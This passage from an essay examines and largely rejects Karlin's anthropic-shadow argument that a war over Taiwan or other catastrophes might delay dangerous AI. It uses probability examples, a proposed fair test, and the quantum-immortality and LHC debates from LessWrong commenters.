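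The rule in the last row gives the wrong answer in a variant of Bostrom's UN++. Suppose a government commits to founding enough colonies to multiply the total human population by a thousand if a fair coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails. Under the rule, the government should be 99.9% confident of heads. But if a thousand worlds tried this, the coin would land tails in about 500 of them.

To avoid the problem, Karlin suggests that future beings may simulate or remember our time, in which case many of them would have experiences like ours. Counting them can favor a future in which we survive, but it also makes it likely that we are simulated, as Bostrom's simulation argument implies.

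The length of the delay is another problem. Turchin commented on Karlin's essay that a war would have to allow many more observers to live while still preventing advanced AI. He thinks five years is far too short and the delay would need to last about a thousand. At 140 million births a year, five years would add 700 million people to the 117 billion born so far. Even under the rule in the last row, this raises a 10% chance of war only to 10.05%, while a thousand years would raise it to about 20%.

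A short delay could matter more if it gave people time to make AI safe. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving if the war happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If we somehow knew that humanity would survive, the probability of the war would rise from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 18\%$$

A commenter on *Quantum Immortality* asks whether a trader in a prediction market would buy shares in a war over Taiwan if a genie truthfully told her that she would become immortal. With these numbers, she should buy a contract that pays a dollar at any price below 18 cents, provided her survival coincides with humanity's. But we have no such guarantee, and even the trader should expect survival without a war in 82% of cases. Karlin also fears that the politics after such a war would leave little room for work on alignment. If so, the war might not improve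 our chances of survival, and the genie's promise would be no reason to expect it.

### The charge of believing in providence

One reader of Karlin's essay, who posts as Ape in the coat, objected that its argument is magic under a new name. The reader thinks nobody would take seriously a claim that God-given psychic powers protect civilization from extinction, and that attributing the protection to anthropic effects leaves the claim the same. Turchin replied that we can already observe one such miracle, because life has lasted about four billion years despite asteroids, supervolcanoes and a brightening Sun.

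A past catastrophe, as in Turchin's example, could have prevented us from existing, but a catastrophe in 2030 can't remove anyone from 2026. People in doomed worlds see the same kind of news today as people in worlds that will survive, with wars and chip shortages only as frequent as ordinary causes make them. The commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* describes the mistake as conditioning on the survival of observers rather than on their existence. Karlin compares the shadow to prophecy in a series of fantasy novels, where fate arranges increasingly unlikely events to stop the villain from winning. He offers no mechanism for this that is consistent with a fair coin, so the criticism seems justified.

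He acknowledges that the theory might be false. AI might also turn out to be safe by default or many decades away, in which case we would need no catastrophe to save us. In 2008, a commenter called steven made a related point about the collider. If survivors had to live in a world without a working collider, they should expect one where people were never inclined to build it, rather than one with a long series of accidents.

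### What could count as evidence

Events that fit the theory are easy to find in hindsight. Someone looking for a shadow over AI can point to the pandemic's effect on supply chains or to cryptocurrency miners who bought up chips. But there is also evidence of the opposite, since Miller and Turchin expected Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to produce three million of its H100 processors in 2024. If slow progress, easy alignment and war are all signs that we will survive, hardly any history could be evidence against the theory.

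A fair test would have to list the events in advance. Suppose forecasters using ordinary methods name ten independent events that would delay AI and give each a 10% chance. The probability that six or more happen is about 1 in 7,000. They would also list ten equally unlikely events that would speed AI up. If many events on both lists happen, the forecasters have probably underestimated how unstable the world is. Only a large excess of delays over accelerations would be evidence for the shadow, and people would still have to rule out a common cause, such as sabotage.

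One war over Taiwan would prove little, because the island's chip factories and the race to build AI already give governments reasons to fight over it. If a believer in the theory expected a war with 80% probability and a skeptic with 15%, its outbreak would favor the theory by about five to one. Someone who had given the theory a one-in-1,000 chance would raise that to about one in 200.

Quantum immortality is even harder to test in public. Turchin thinks a person who reached 140 would have evidence for it. But on most branches, other people would see her die at an ordinary age, so they should find that believers live no longer than anyone else.

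### What believers should do

Believing in quantum immortality doesn't make the branches where people die unimportant. Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post that even if some version of him always survived somewhere, he wouldn't want to kill off most of the other versions. If someone accepts ten gambles, each with a small reward and a 50% chance of death, she will be alive on only one branch in 1,024, and her friends will have lost her on all the rest.

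Yudkowsky had also asked whether, if the collider failed a hundred times in a row, people should keep it ready and fire it only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism. If the collider were deadly, firing it would leave no survivors on the branches where the disaster happened. The commenter Yvain considered ten branches, one of which suffers a terrorist attack. Firing the collider kills everyone on that branch and does nothing for the other nine, which were never going to be attacked. Terrorism becomes rarer among survivors only because the policy kills everyone on the attacked branch.

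Karlin recommends stoicism, on the grounds that nobody can escape a prophecy and that warnings make no difference. But even if we knew that humanity would survive, the reason might be that people listened to a warning and acted on it. He also advises people to prepare for a war between great powers, perhaps with a long stay in Latin America. From ordinary evidence, he puts the risk of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at between 10% and 50%, which would be reason enough to prepare even without a prophecy.
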